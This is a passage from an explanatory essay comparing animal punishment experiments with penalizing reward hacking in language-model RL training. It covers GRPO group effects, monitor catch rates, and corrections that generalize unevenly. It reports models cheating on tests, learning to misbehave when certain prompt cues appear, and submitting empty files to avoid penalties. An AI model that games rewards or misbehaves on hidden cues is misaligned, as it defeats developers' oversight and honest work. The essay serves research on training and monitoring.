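None of the experiments on models described so far raised a penalty gradually. There is still good reason, unrelated to habituation, to expect poor results from doing so. While the penalty is too light, cheating still earns more reward, so training reinforces it. Once 99 percent of the model's answers are cheats, about 85 percent of groups of 16 contain only cheats. GRPO relies on comparing answers within a group, so even a much heavier penalty would not discourage cheating in those groups.

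Fontes and colleagues also found some evidence that low shocks worked better after the rats had experienced high ones. Models might behave similarly, but for a different reason, since the smallest penalty that discourages cheating in the puzzle environment falls as the model solves more puzzles. A developer who starts with a heavy penalty could therefore reduce it as the model gets better at honest work, but nobody has tested this.

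### When punishment stops

In experiments published in 1944, Estes trained rats to press a lever for food and then stopped the food. For the first 40 minutes without food, some of the rats received a shock every time they pressed. Their pressing fell sharply, but it rose again after the shocks ended, even though there was still no food. In one group, it rose above the level of rats that had never been shocked.

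Estes concluded that the shocks had made the rats afraid of the lever and the box without weakening their habit of pressing the lever. To test this, he left some rats in the box for two hours with the lever removed. When he put the lever back, these rats resumed pressing much faster than rats that had not spent the extra two hours there, presumably because their fear of the box had faded.

Model training has no counterpart to this kind of recovery, in which animals resumed pressing in a final phase when presses brought neither food nor shock. When all of a model's answers earn the same reward, their scores produce no updates, so a suppressed behavior stays as rare as it was. Running the model on prompts without penalties also leaves its weights unchanged, so it has no equivalent of the animals' time in the box. When a suppressed behavior returned in the studies of reactivation, further training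 had caused the return.

Estes found that stronger shocks suppressed rats' lever pressing for longer, and that a long period of severe shocks could delay recovery indefinitely. Another experiment with rats also found faster recovery after weaker shocks. This is the animal result most relevant to whether a heavy penalty makes a correction last, but the proposed cause is that fear takes longer to fade after stronger shocks. The experiments on further training of models didn't vary the penalty size, so they don't show whether models follow the same pattern.

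Church also reports that when a mild punishment ends, pigeons may temporarily peck more than if they had never been punished. In a model trained with a learned baseline, ending a penalty does not, on average, favor cheating in the same way. Suppose the model always cheats, and the baseline has adjusted to a penalty of 30. If the developer switches off the monitor, each cheat scores 30 points above the baseline, but an honest solution would have the same advantage.

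### A new place, a week's delay and the return of food

Punishing a behavior in one place may not suppress it in another. Bouton and Schepers (2015) trained rats to press a lever in one box, then punished them with shocks for pressing it in a second. The rats pressed again in both the first box and a third box where they had never received a shock. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues cite similar results for rats that press a lever for alcohol.

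A later experiment compared punishment with extinction, which means no longer rewarding the behavior. Rats learned to press for food in one box, then moved to a second box with different patterns, flooring and smells. For four days there, 12 rats received occasional shocks for pressing but still earned food, while another 8 received neither food nor shocks. When the rats returned to the first box, both groups resumed pressing to about the same extent. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment*, a review of such experiments, explains both results as new learning that interferes with the original habit only in certain surroundings.

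This finding fits cases where training changed a model's behavior more in some contexts than in others. Anthropic's safety training, for example, worked better in chat than on agent tasks. The causes are partly similar, because in both animals and models the new behavior depends on cues present during the correction. But models don't always return to the old behavior in a new setting. Penalties for cheating on number puzzles also reduced cheating on programming problems, where no penalty applied.

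Rats also resumed pressing after a week in their home cages, to a similar extent whether they had undergone punishment or extinction. A model has no equivalent because its weights don't change in storage. If the prompt and sampling settings are the same, it gives each answer the same probability a year later. Its users may send different kinds of prompts by then, but that changes the setting as well as the time elapsed.

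When pressing earned food again, the rats that had gone through extinction relearned the habit faster than they had first learned it, while the punished rats took about as long as the first time. The researchers suggest that the punished rats had already learned to hold back while food was available, so the return of food was less of a change.

The advantage of punishment over extinction does not carry over to model training, so it is not a reason to penalize hacks instead of just removing their reward. Reinforcement learning adds the reward and the penalty together before the update. A hack that earns 3 points for passing the tests and loses 3 to the monitor receives the same update as one that never earned the 3 points. Training therefore gives the model no separate experience of holding back while a reward is available.

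### When a shock signals food

A shock can also signal whether food is available. Church describes an experiment by Holz and Azrin (1961) in which pigeons had some sessions where pecking brought both food and shocks, and other sessions where it brought neither. After Holz and Azrin stopped the food altogether, the pigeons pecked far faster when pecking still brought shocks than when it didn't, presumably because shocks had previously meant that food was available.

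Estes's rats may have resumed pressing because the end of the shocks signaled that food was back. They had received shocks only after the food stopped. Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*. Two groups of rats first received both food and shocks for pressing, and a third received only food. No group received food in the next three phases, while the shocks started and stopped at different times. There was some evidence that the shocks acted as a signal in the third group, which had received them only when there was no food. The other changes in pressing seemed to come from the unpleasantness of the shocks.

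A penalty can't act as a signal in this way because the model never receives it as input, but text in the prompt can. If certain words reliably occur when misbehavior goes unpunished or earns a reward, a model can learn to misbehave when it sees them, as one did with the style of request that Khursheed and colleagues used. The pigeon experiment is therefore relevant to designing monitoring.

### A rewarded alternative

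Punishment works better when the animal has another way to earn a reward. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues recommend including a rewarded, unpunished response in experiments, partly because it makes suppression of the punished response more stable. In *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, punishment reduced rats' responding for sucrose much more than their responding for cocaine. But when the rats could get sucrose instead, punishment did suppress their responding for cocaine.

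Punishing errors can also speed up learning when one choice is right and the other is wrong. Muenzinger (1934) trained rats to choose between a black card and a white one, with food behind the correct card. According to Church, rats that received a weak shock for each wrong choice averaged 10.8 errors in 100 trials, compared with 30.0 for rats without shocks.

Of all the animal findings, this one has the most support from experiments on models. Penalties alone worked much better when models already produced some right answers, and adding a small reward for those answers made training more reliable. Part of the reason is specific to models, because lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others. A rat can do nothing, and the nearest equivalent for a model is to produce an empty file or refuse to answer. Models have moved toward both when honest attempts risked a penalty.

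### Occasional punishment

In general, punishing a larger share of responses suppresses them more. Church notes that a shock strong enough to suppress a behavior when it follows most responses may have no effect when it follows them only occasionally. Occasional punishment may also make a behavior last longer once its reward stops, as Linden (1976) found in *The effect of intensity and frequency of intermittent punishment in acquisition*.

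Linden's rats ran down an alley for food six times a day. For ten days, two, three or four of the daily runs ended in food with a shock, or in no food. For the next ten days, the rats received neither food nor shocks. The table ranks the groups by how long they kept running in those last ten days, with 1 for the most persistent.

| What happened on the affected runs | 2 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs | 4 of 6 runs |
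|---|---|---|---|
| No food | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Food and a 150-volt shock | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Food and a 175-volt shock | 5 | 8 | 9 |

Rats that had always received food and never been shocked gave up first, ranking tenth in persistence. Among the punished rats, the most persistent had received the weaker shock on half their runs. Among rats given the stronger shock, those shocked least often persisted longest. Linden explains that the rats had learned to keep running while expecting something unpleasant, which prepared them for the frustration of finding no food. The effect was greatest when the shock and the frustration were most alike.

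These shocks were too weak to stop the rats during training. Most punished groups slowed down at first but were running normally again within four days. The result is therefore a reason to avoid ineffective punishment, but not occasional punishment that works.

Linden's explanation doesn't carry over to the training methods described here, because a penalty doesn't give a model practice at carrying on despite an unpleasant expectation. The final test doesn't carry over either, since a model that receives neither rewards nor penalties doesn't change. Patchy detection can leave a model cheating, but it does so because the missed cheats still earn rewards, especially if the monitor always misses the same kind.

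### Fear of the surroundings

Shocks can suppress behavior even when they don't depend on what the animal does. In an experiment by Hunt and Brady (1955), described by Church, one group of rats received a shock for every lever press during a three-minute signal. Another group received two shocks at the end of the signal regardless of what they did. Both groups almost stopped pressing during the signal. The second group also pressed less at other times, crouched and froze, and took longer to recover. The first group mostly started to press and then stopped.

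Fear of this kind doesn't always last. The experiment that compared punishment with extinction included 12 rats that were shocked whenever the punished rats were, regardless of what they themselves were doing. These 12 rats pressed less at first but were back to their original level by the fourth day, while the rats whose own presses caused the shocks kept pressing less.

Punished animals can come to fear whatever was nearby at the time, but model training has no counterpart to this. If a monitor flagged a random tenth of all answers, cheats and honest programs would lose the same amount of reward on average, so neither would gain an advantage. The flags would add noise but no overall pressure to stop working. Corrections do spread to related behavior, but this is because the behaviors depend on some of the same weights.

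In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the model handed in empty files because of how the monitor scored honest programs, not because of the size of the penalty in itself. The model may look like a rat that is too frightened to press a lever, and a developer who interpreted the empty files as fear might reduce the penalty instead of fixing the monitor.

### Frequent fines and severe fines

Experiments on people come closer than most animal studies to comparing penalty frequency with penalty size. In four studies with a total of 816 students and online participants, people repeatedly had the chance to break a rule for gain. Some faced frequent inspections with small fines, and others faced rare inspections with large fines that cost the same on average. Frequent small fines prevented more violations, even when the researchers announced the fine in advance. The difference was larger for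 people who broke the rule more often without enforcement.

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, used a game with similarly matched losses. The 267 players earned points by clicking on two planets, one of which could trigger a pirate attack. For one group, a click on that planet had a 10 percent chance of triggering an attack that took 40 percent of their points. For the other group, the chance was 40 percent and the loss was 10 percent. Players who faced frequent small losses avoided the dangerous planet more.

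Some players in both studies may not have realized what a rare penalty was for. Zeng and colleagues found that some people worked out the cause from experience, others changed their behavior only after reading an explanation, and a third group continued even after reading it. A model doesn't have to work out which answer brought the penalty, because the training code applies the penalty directly to that answer. But the model may still need many examples to learn which part of the answer was at fault.

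The inspection studies link their result to people's tendency to underweight rare events. People may do this because they rely on a handful of recent experiences. If an inspector catches 10 percent of violations, someone who remembers only their last eight violations has a 43 percent chance of remembering no fine. At the same catch rate, a GRPO group with eight cheating responses is equally likely to contain no penalty to learn from.

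In people, the advantage of frequent enforcement disappeared when the less frequent inspections were still moderately common, whereas in GRPO it would only shrink. In the earlier example of eight cheats and eight honest solutions, a monitor that catches half the cheats would exert a little over half the pressure of one that catches them all, whatever the size of the penalty. The experiments with people support frequent mild penalties in GRPO, but the reason to prefer them there is group normalization, so a developer who leaves it out can't rely on those experiments.
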